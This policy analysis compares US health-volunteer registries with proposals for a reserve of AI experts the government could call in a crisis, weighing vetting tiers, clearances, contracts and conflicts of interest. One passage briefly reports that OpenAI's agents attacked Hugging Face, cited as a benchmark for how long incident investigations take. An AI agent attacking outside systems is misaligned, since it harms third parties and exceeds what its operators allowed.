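HHS had issued an earlier version of its technical standards in June 2005, two months before Hurricane Katrina displaced about 2 million people. State registries were still immature, and three years after the 2002 law, the government was again collecting volunteers' names during the disaster. On September 3, five days after the storm came ashore in Louisiana, HHS announced a new website and telephone line for health workers who wanted to help.

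The system also did not cover the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. The interstate compact and the uniform act apply between American states, so they could not authorize a registered nurse to work in Port-au-Prince. Even the later federal liability rule covers only treatment in the states named in an emergency declaration. A registry could confirm that a volunteer was a nurse, but someone else had to arrange her permission to work, transport and supervision. A government that sent AI experts to help a foreign company would have the same difficulty.

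In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Governor Gavin Newsom invited people to join a new California Health Corps. By May, 93,000 had responded, but about 60,000 of them lacked a valid license, according to AP's *Most California Health Corps Enlistees Not Eligible To Join*.

In January 2021, AP's *California is desperate, but volunteer health corps dwindles* reported that 95,000 people had originally expressed interest in the corps and 14 were working in the field. According to KTVU, a television station that carried the story, about a third of the 95,000 had valid licenses, about 4,600 qualified, and 850 signed up. The state needed 3,000 temporary medical workers at the time and had about a third of that number.

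The 14 volunteers were counted at a single point in time, so more may have served earlier. Newsom called the program "incredibly effective". Checking licenses beforehand would have removed most unqualified applicants before the crisis, but it would not have prevented the losses after that step. Fewer than one in five of the qualified people joined, even though the state offered pay. Few had the experience to treat the sickest patients, and some may already have been working elsewhere.

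Volunteers could also end up with nothing to do. California later set up a website to match people with vaccination clinics. By May 7, 2021, only two clinics had listed openings, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Willing to help but nowhere to go*. Volunteers had logged about 2,200 hours through the site, slightly more than one person works full-time in a year.

The Medical Reserve Corps did better, although its results are harder to count. In September 2019 its units reported 102,767 health volunteers, 43 percent of them nurses, according to GAO. By late March 2020, Iserson reports, about 100 of roughly 850 units were helping with COVID-19 by answering telephones, tracing contacts and sometimes supporting tests. Many more joined later. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) describes interviews with leaders in six states and Puerto Rico. Leaders in four of the seven places said that work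 such as mass vaccination would have been impossible without volunteers, one of whom had worked at 70 clinics.

GAO's interviews are good evidence that the corps can help. After the Maui wildfires of 2023, for example, the local unit had no leader, but volunteers filled the gap and units on other islands sent people for several months. The interviews don't show how often the corps helps, because GAO chose places that had used volunteers in the pandemic, and unit leaders have some reason to praise their own programs.

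Experience abroad suggests that a registry is most useful for checking people. In Malaysia, the lack of a registry slowed early deployment because screening the many volunteers took so long, according to *Workforce Mobilization From the National Institutes of Health*. In Paris, an engineer built an application to match trainee doctors with hospitals within 48 hours, as described in *Junior doctors* (2020). The trainees were already part of the hospital system, so the organizers could focus on who was free and where to send them.

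### Stale records and uncertain funding

The 2025 GAO audit found that there was no reliable count of Medical Reserve Corps volunteers. Units are supposed to update their numbers every quarter, but in July 2024 about 70 percent of the volunteer counts had no date showing when they were last updated. For 41 percent of units, the number had not changed between 2020 and 2023, although leaders told GAO that membership had risen sharply during the pandemic and then fallen.

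The number of units fell from 838 in 2019 to about 700. GAO considered the membership counts too unreliable to publish because HHS could not tell whether a unit's membership had stayed the same or its leader had stopped reporting. Some leaders admitted that they had not made the required updates. HHS staff had also missed some of the yearly assessments meant to show what each unit could do. HHS accepted GAO's recommendations to fix both problems.

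These figures cover the corps, not the state registries, but some volunteers belong to both. Even accurate records can overstate how many people will come, because a nurse on a registry may be ill or caring for patients at her own hospital. GAO found that volunteers responding to Hurricane Fiona in Puerto Rico in 2022 were also coping with the storm's damage to their own lives.

The law authorizes $5 million a year for ESAR-VHP only through fiscal year 2023, and the March 2026 text of the U.S. Code lists no later amount. Congress often funds programs after their authorization expires, and ASPR still invites health workers to register, so the registries may still be operating. Even the full $5 million, divided equally among the 50 states, would give each only $100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one employee.

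In 2023, HHS awarded 33 states and other jurisdictions between $376,000 and $2.5 million each in extra funding for the Medical Reserve Corps. *A Legal Lifeline in Emergencies*, an undated blog article, predicts that federal support will shrink and notes that ASPR has removed its page about the corps. This is weak evidence of a cut, but planners should not assume that a volunteer reserve will keep its funding between emergencies.

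### Licenses and loyalty

A health registry can work quickly because a licensing board has already done the hardest part of the vetting. The board has required a degree and examinations, and it keeps a public record of the doctor's license and any discipline, which hospitals can check in minutes. According to Iserson, a national database covers more than a million physicians and physician assistants, and its operators gave hospitals free access during COVID-19.

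| What officials need to know | Health volunteer | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right person? | Identity documents | Identity documents |
| Can she do the work? | License, certification and current hospital work | Past work, publications and colleagues' opinions |
| Has she abused a position of trust? | Board discipline and the federal exclusion list | Court records and former employers |
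| Will she protect secrets? | Outside the registry's main checks | A clearance investigation if the work is classified |
| May she enter the workplace? | Hospital privileges | The agency's or AI company's permission |

A state is supposed to produce a verified list of nurses in a day, but a Top Secret clearance decision takes months, partly because no public record shows whether someone will keep a secret.

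A hospital can have its own staff supervise an inexperienced volunteer, and they may catch an error before it harms a patient. But once an AI researcher has read a secret report, a supervisor can't undo the disclosure, so more of the checking has to happen before she starts.

Skill is also harder to check in AI. HHS requires states to cover an occupation only if it has distinct duties, provides or supports patient care, and has verifiable credentials. AI safety has no license, and no recognized board certifies people to test whether a model is deceiving its developers. HHS's rules for Levels 2 and 4 offer a partial substitute by letting a state rely on a professional peer or on documented experience. This could work quite well in a small field, but experts might vouch for their friends and overlook good people they don't know.

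### Which features would help with AI experts

Tiers would also work well for AI emergency staffing, because they let officials use people before every check is complete. A Level 4 health volunteer can help in a shelter while a Level 1 doctor treats patients in a hospital. For AI experts, the tiers would have to record skill and access separately, since a person may have machine learning expertise but no clearance, or the reverse.

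Advance legal agreements are at least as important. The interstate compact has existed for decades but still excludes many of the people needed in an emergency, namely private employees. An agreement for AI experts would have to cover university and company staff from the start, and settle confidentiality, liability, pay and their right to return to their jobs. AI companies would also have to sign it.

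Regular rechecks would help only if someone were responsible for doing them. HHS's six-month interval suits licenses, which can expire or be restricted. For AI experts, a yearly check of skills, employer, financial interests and willingness to serve might be enough, with continuous vetting for those who hold clearances. The registry should record the date of each answer so that officials can tell whether an unchanged record has been rechecked.

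Drills would show how many members of a reserve respond when called. If a reserve of 500 AI experts joined at the same rate as California's qualified volunteers, about 92 would take part. This is not a forecast, because the rate comes from a different profession and an improvised program. A reserve could measure its own rate by calling everyone on an ordinary weekday and asking who could start the next morning.

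An AI reserve would not have the health system's speed or its ability to absorb large losses. California could lose thousands of volunteers and still find other nurses, but an AI reserve might have only three people who understand a particular model. Those people might work for the company where the crisis began, which would need them itself.

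## Arranging access in advance for an AI reserve

In June 2026 President Trump told the government to begin building a reserve of outside AI experts, seven months after researchers published a plan for one. Its members would be useful in the first week of a crisis only if officials and companies had already finished most of the vetting, contracts and ethics reviews. Similarly, a state can call on its registered nurses because licensing boards and hospitals have already checked them.

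### The National AI Reserve Corps

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), O'Brien, Williams and colleagues proposed a National AI Reserve Corps. LawAI staff wrote the report with researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA.

The corps would consist of technical experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would clear them before any emergency, and they would keep their ordinary jobs and take part in regular joint exercises. When called up, they would become special government employees for a short period, with pay and job protection similar to a military reservist's. LawAI thinks the corps may be the only one of its six proposals that could close the talent gap by itself.

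Protecting reserve members' jobs would probably take a new law, because special government employee status does not require a company to hold someone's job open. Congress passed laws giving that protection to military reservists and members of federal disaster medical teams.

The government cannot match an AI researcher's pay. An engineer who earns $1 million a year makes about $38,000 in two weeks. Her company could keep paying her during the call-up, but it would then be paying someone who was advising the government about the company's own industry. Academics and independent researchers would depend more on the government's pay.

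LawAI suggests four possible hosts: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House could direct every agency, but a new president might drop the program. Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several company researchers told LawAI they would be reluctant to join it. The center already tests companies' models, but it is tiny. The Energy Department has AI staff, secure rooms and its own clearance system, so it could probably get members cleared most easily. One office could also keep the list of members while another sponsored their clearances.

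### Contracts and hiring powers

Some of LawAI's other proposals would be easier to start. Agencies could find out which of their contractors employ AI specialists and add a clause to future contracts that lets the agency call on those specialists in a crisis. They could also sign "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on retainer.

Agencies could arrange access on a larger scale through indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contracts, in which the government and several companies agree on terms in advance and an agency orders work when it needs it. If the companies employ cleared specialists, a single order could bring them in quickly. LawAI warns that new contracts like these take a long time to set up, so agencies would have to start well before a crisis.

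A retainer mainly pays for readiness. At an assumed $10,000 a year each, retaining 100 experts would cost $1 million a year. The fee would mean little to someone with a seven-figure salary, but in return the government could require them to keep their forms current, attend a drill and answer the phone.

LawAI also examined the powers that agencies already have to bring in outsiders, and found a gap in each.

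| Route | Whom it could bring in | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retainer or open-ended contract | Contractors' staff and individual experts | Only officials can make the government's decisions |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities and other eligible organizations, at shared cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Individuals, including company staff | They can't do work that regular employees already do |
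| Schedule A appointment, which skips competitive hiring | Individuals, including company staff | The employer and the government can't share the cost |

LawAI wants Congress to create a hiring authority specifically for AI crises, or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create a Schedule A category for them. Congress could instead extend the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

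These changes could shorten the three to six months that even the faster hiring routes take, but a new employee would still have to wait for a clearance. A reserve lets members complete both hiring and clearance before anyone needs them.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute in March 2026, similarly calls for a "Tech Force Reserve" of technical experts who would serve without interrupting their private careers.

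### The reserve that Trump ordered

Section 5(b) of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave OPM's director 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. He must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult seven other officials and the relevant intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the future members as "top non-governmental experts".

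Trump did not specify the reserve's size, its members' pay or whether they would hold clearances, and he made the work subject to available funds. The order requires OPM only to initiate efforts, so the office could have met the deadline with a planning meeting. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed clearance timelines among its practical challenges.

*Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Dagens, 2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Sun, describes the clearest public sign of progress, a draft recruitment website that OPM briefly put online on December 1. A spokesperson said staff had published it in error. The site invited private-sector technology workers to join an on-call force, keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would "help federal leaders understand where advanced models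 are reliable, where they fail".

Members would have to be US citizens with security clearances and would probably become special government employees. They would not advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM wrote that it was still working on conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials, so two months after the deadline it apparently had a recruitment page but no finished rules. Dagens is a secondhand source and its writer may have used AI to prepare the article, so small details could be wrong.

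The wording doesn't make clear whether applicants need a current clearance or would be cleared after OPM selects them. Requiring a current clearance would let OPM recruit quickly and avoid the investigation queue, but it would draw mainly on defense contractors, National Laboratories and recent officials, and miss most people at AI companies and universities. If members are cleared after selection, some agency has to sponsor each one and wait about five months for a typical Top Secret decision. The researcher's Indian colleague would be excluded under either reading.

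The draft also describes a narrower job than the memorandum. Trump ordered support for federal work on AI national security issues in general, while the website mentioned only the Defense Department. If the model weights were stolen, Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the FBI might need help at least as much.

OPM's record with Tech Force, a related program, suggests that recruitment will be slow. In December 2025, the office planned to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two years of full-time federal work and hoped to place most of them by the end of March 2026 (Duffy 2025, *US government launches 'Tech Force' to hire AI talent*). By November 17, 2026, the program had brought in about 500 engineers (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), or about 45 a month since the launch. A part-time reserve requires less of its members, but OPM would have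 to rely on other agencies to sponsor clearances for any who lack them. LawAI had warned in *US Tech Force* that clearances would delay the program and suggested interim clearances to save months.

Another decision may come in early 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now leads a White House task force that has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). His office also sets clearance policy, so he could tell agencies that a named role in a crisis plan counts as a foreseeable need for access. That would remove the main legal doubt about keeping reservists eligible on standby.

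### A layered design

Officials could give every reserve member the quick checks and save the slow ones for people whose roles require them. If about one in five responders needs a clearance while companies lead AI development, a reserve of 500 would need about 100 cleared members. The numbers below for company approval and SCI are assumptions.

| Layer | Members | Time to allow before a crisis |
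|---|---|---|
| Identity and skills | 500 | Days |
| Confidentiality and conflict terms | 500 | Weeks |
| Company pre-approval | 200 | One to two months per company, judging by the autumn of 2026 |
| Secret or Top Secret eligibility | 100 | 85 days for Secret and 148 for Top Secret, on average |
| SCI approval | 20 | No published time |

Vetting 100 of the 500 people and keeping them under continuous vetting for five years would cost about $631,000 at the price civilian agencies pay for a standard Top Secret investigation.

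Before recruiting anyone, agencies should list the AI specialists they already employ and the clearances those people hold, as LawAI recommends. The list would show which crisis roles need outsiders and give a sponsor written evidence that existing staff can't fill a particular role.

Checking an applicant's identity takes minutes, but checking their skill takes more effort. Two people from different employers who have worked with the applicant could vouch for a specific ability, such as finding a hidden backdoor in a model. A short practical test would catch some applicants whose friends vouched for skills they lack. Foreign citizens could join at this level and do unclassified work.

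Every member would then sign a confidentiality agreement that allows her to warn named officials about an imminent danger. She would also declare her shares, her employer and her spouse's employer. Ethics lawyers can't know which company a crisis will involve, but they could start with likely ones, the six that signed the White House accord, and record beforehand whether each member may advise on each company, may not, or needs a waiver. For 500 members, that would mean 3,000 short answers, most of them easy.

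A company would receive the names of reserve members with relevant skills, screen them itself, and sign a standing contract with those it accepts. The contract should settle who pays for a leak, what the member may publish, and which computers the member uses. It should also list the records the company will hand over after an incident, because getting those may take longer than getting permission to enter the building.

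The sponsoring agency would apply for eligibility only for members who have a named role in its crisis plan. Most would need only Secret, though a few would need Top Secret to read intelligence and write unclassified summaries for everyone else. The agency should run the suitability review at the same time as the clearance investigation, as LawAI also recommends. Once granted eligibility, these members would join continuous vetting and meet with a security officer once a year. Members without eligibility would confirm their details annually.

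Once a year, the host would call all 500 members without warning on an ordinary working day. It would record who answered, who could start the next morning, and whether their accounts worked. Cleared members would also do an exercise with a few Secret documents, and companies could use the same day to test their standing contracts.

In a real emergency, a duty officer would choose people by skill, then check them for conflicts of interest and other commitments. If an agency had appointed members in advance with no duty days, it could skip the hiring process. A security officer would brief the members who held clearances, and the holder of each report would confirm their need to know. Their accounts would close on a fixed date unless someone outside the team extended them.

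Reservists would still need competent government staff to work with. According to Dagens, Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists described temporary outside advisers as a "band aid" and said the government needs more than that. The administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, including more than a thousand at its main cybersecurity agency. An agency with no AI staff of its own might not know what to ask a reservist or whether to believe the answer.

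### Four people called on the same Monday

Suppose that after the theft of the weights an agency calls four people on the same morning:

- the university researcher, whom nobody has vetted
- a consultant to the agency who holds an interim Top Secret clearance
- the former laboratory specialist, now at a rival AI company, who is eligible for Top Secret as a reservist
- the Indian colleague, whom the victim company approved last year and the government can't clear

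In the table, Monday is day 0.

| Person | Company's records | Top Secret reports | SCI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Day 9 | Day 17 with an interim clearance; about day 148 without one | Later; no published time |
| Consultant | Day 9 | Day 1, for subjects her interim clearance covers | Separate approval; no published time |
| Specialist | Day 9, if the company admits a rival's employee | Day 1 | Day 2, if the authority approved him beforehand |
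| Indian colleague | Day 1 | Never | Never |

The nine days are the time between OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its agreement with outside investigators. OpenAI already knew METR well, so investigators it didn't know might wait longer. The 17 days allow three for completing the form and 14 for early checks and a decision on an interim clearance. The 14 days are a guess because agencies don't publish times for interim clearances. The 148 days are the latest government-wide average, though a priority case might take about a month.

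The table also assumes that all four can start work without a new federal appointment. If the agency had to hire the researcher through an ordinary fast route, the three to six months of paperwork could delay her longer than the interim clearance. It further assumes that the ethics lawyers have given the specialist a waiver to advise on a rival, and that the government has not put the stolen model under export controls, which could shut out the colleague.

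The researcher gets her interim clearance three days after a two-week crisis ends. While she waits, she could test public models and, after day 9, help with the company's records. If intelligence pointed to an imminent attack, an agency head could show her one report within hours. If the early checks took five days instead of 14, she would be reading Top Secret reports on day 8, and the specialist's standby eligibility would have saved a week. If doubts about her brother abroad kept her from getting the interim clearance, standby eligibility would have saved months.

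The consultant looks as well placed as the specialist only inside her own agency, because other agencies may refuse to accept her interim clearance. The Energy Department, for example, could turn her away on Wednesday but would generally have to accept the specialist's eligibility.

People who have permission to start may still have to wait for the records they need. The Hugging Face investigators got nearly complete records only 17 days after they signed. At that pace, the researcher would have nearly complete records on day 26 and the colleague on day 18. Pre-approval saves the colleague eight days, and a standing contract that names the records in advance might save more.

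The specialist and the colleague would do best as a pair. On Tuesday the specialist reads the classified reporting on the thieves' computers, and the colleague starts measuring what the company's copy of the model can do. Once an official approves an unclassified summary of the reporting, perhaps on Wednesday, they can work out together how soon the thieves could run the model. The agency needs only one clearance, and neither man needs both a clearance and access to the company's model.

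### Need to know for a task that doesn't exist yet

Nobody can decide that a reservist needs a particular intelligence report before the report exists. A critic might conclude that advance clearance achieves little, because the final permission always has to wait.

This objection fails for Secret and ordinary Top Secret reports. The holder of a report can decide on need to know in minutes if the reader is already eligible and has a clear task. A crisis plan can describe the tasks in general terms, such as judging whether thieves could run a stolen model, and name the officials who will decide on need to know during the crisis.

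The objection is much stronger for SCI, because the responsible authority approves people for particular compartments and may not know which ones a crisis will involve. Planners can guess some of them. In the June memorandum, Trump told the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI technologies, so a handful of members could get approval for that material in advance. But if a crisis depended on an unexpected source, they would still have to wait for approval like everyone else.

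### Employers who won't let people go

LawAI expects outside organizations to resist lending staff whose skills they need themselves during a crisis. The victim of the theft would need its security engineers more than the government would, and its rivals would need theirs to check their own systems.

A legal right to return to work would not solve this. It would stop a company from dismissing a member who reported for duty, but her manager could still beg her to stay, and she might agree that she was more useful there. Paying employers for lost time could help with universities, where a few weeks' salary matters, but it would hardly influence a company trying to save its most valuable asset.

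The government should recruit more people than it expects to need. If members responded at the rate of California's qualified health volunteers, fewer than one in five, the government would have to call about 108 people to get 20. With a limit of 50 members from any one company, the reserve would also lose at most a tenth of its people to a crisis at that company. These measures would help keep the team at full size, but they can't replace the three people who know a particular model. The government should arrange to work with those people at their company.

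### The same expert on several lists

A well-known researcher could belong to OPM's reserve, hold a retainer from the Energy Department, serve in the military reserves and be on her own company's emergency team. LawAI warns that agencies that don't share information could compete for the same few people in a crisis. If three agencies each listed 100 experts and 40 names appeared on all three lists, the government would have at most 220 people instead of the 300 it had planned on.

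The easiest weakness to fix is that several agencies may be relying on the same people. Health registries already ask volunteers about other commitments. Each member of an AI reserve could name one organization that has first call on her, and the host could check names across lists before agencies wrote them into their plans. Agencies would need some discipline to do this, since each benefits from having well-known experts on its own list.

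### The list as a target

A foreign intelligence service would like to know whom the government plans to call in an AI emergency, what each person can do and which of them hold clearances. OPM, which is in charge of creating the reserve, disclosed in 2015 that intruders had stolen its vetting files.

In October 2026 a transparency group published internal records on more than 41,000 Homeland Security employees and contractors, according to *41,000 Homeland Security Records, a Camera in Your Speaker* (HR NEWS, 2026). The records included names of internal systems and references to undercover programs. The group said hackers had taken the records from the department's single sign-on service, a routine office tool that someone might easily forget to treat as secret.

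Supporters of a reserve can point out that most AI experts' names and skills are already easy to find from their papers and employers. But someone who stole the reserve's records would also learn who had a clearance, who owned which shares and who was willing to help the government. The thief could also use the telephone numbers to send members false instructions on the day of a crisis.

The host can reduce the damage by keeping skills, finances and clearance levels in separate systems, with code numbers in place of names. Members should have a way to confirm that a call is genuine, such as a number to ring back. Losing the list would still do harm, which is another reason to keep the cleared group small.

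### Who chooses the members

A government that picks its own advisers may pick people who agree with it, or people whose companies want its business. The Army Reserve already has a unit for technology executives, Detachment 201, whose members have included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill had joined and that ethics watchdogs were seeking answers. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which relied on special government employees, drew similar criticism.

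OPM's draft rule bars members from advising on matters tied to their own employers. This addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not cover an engineer who judges her employer's rival, and it excludes the people who know the affected system best. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who commented on the draft for The Washington Sun, said that even unpaid roles carry strict rules and that earlier attempts had "been difficult."

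Company pre-approval would also let a company refuse its critics. The host could ask the company for a written security reason for each refusal and publish the number of refusals by company. That would discourage abuse, but no law would force a company to let a critic in.

Disclosure won't make an employee of one AI company independent of the industry. The government could let such members explain how a system works and let people without shares in any AI company judge how dangerous it is. It might reserve 100 of the 500 places for people without shares and let an outside panel choose them. These members would often be academics and nonprofit researchers who had never worked on the newest models, so they would need the drills and the time inside companies more than anyone else.
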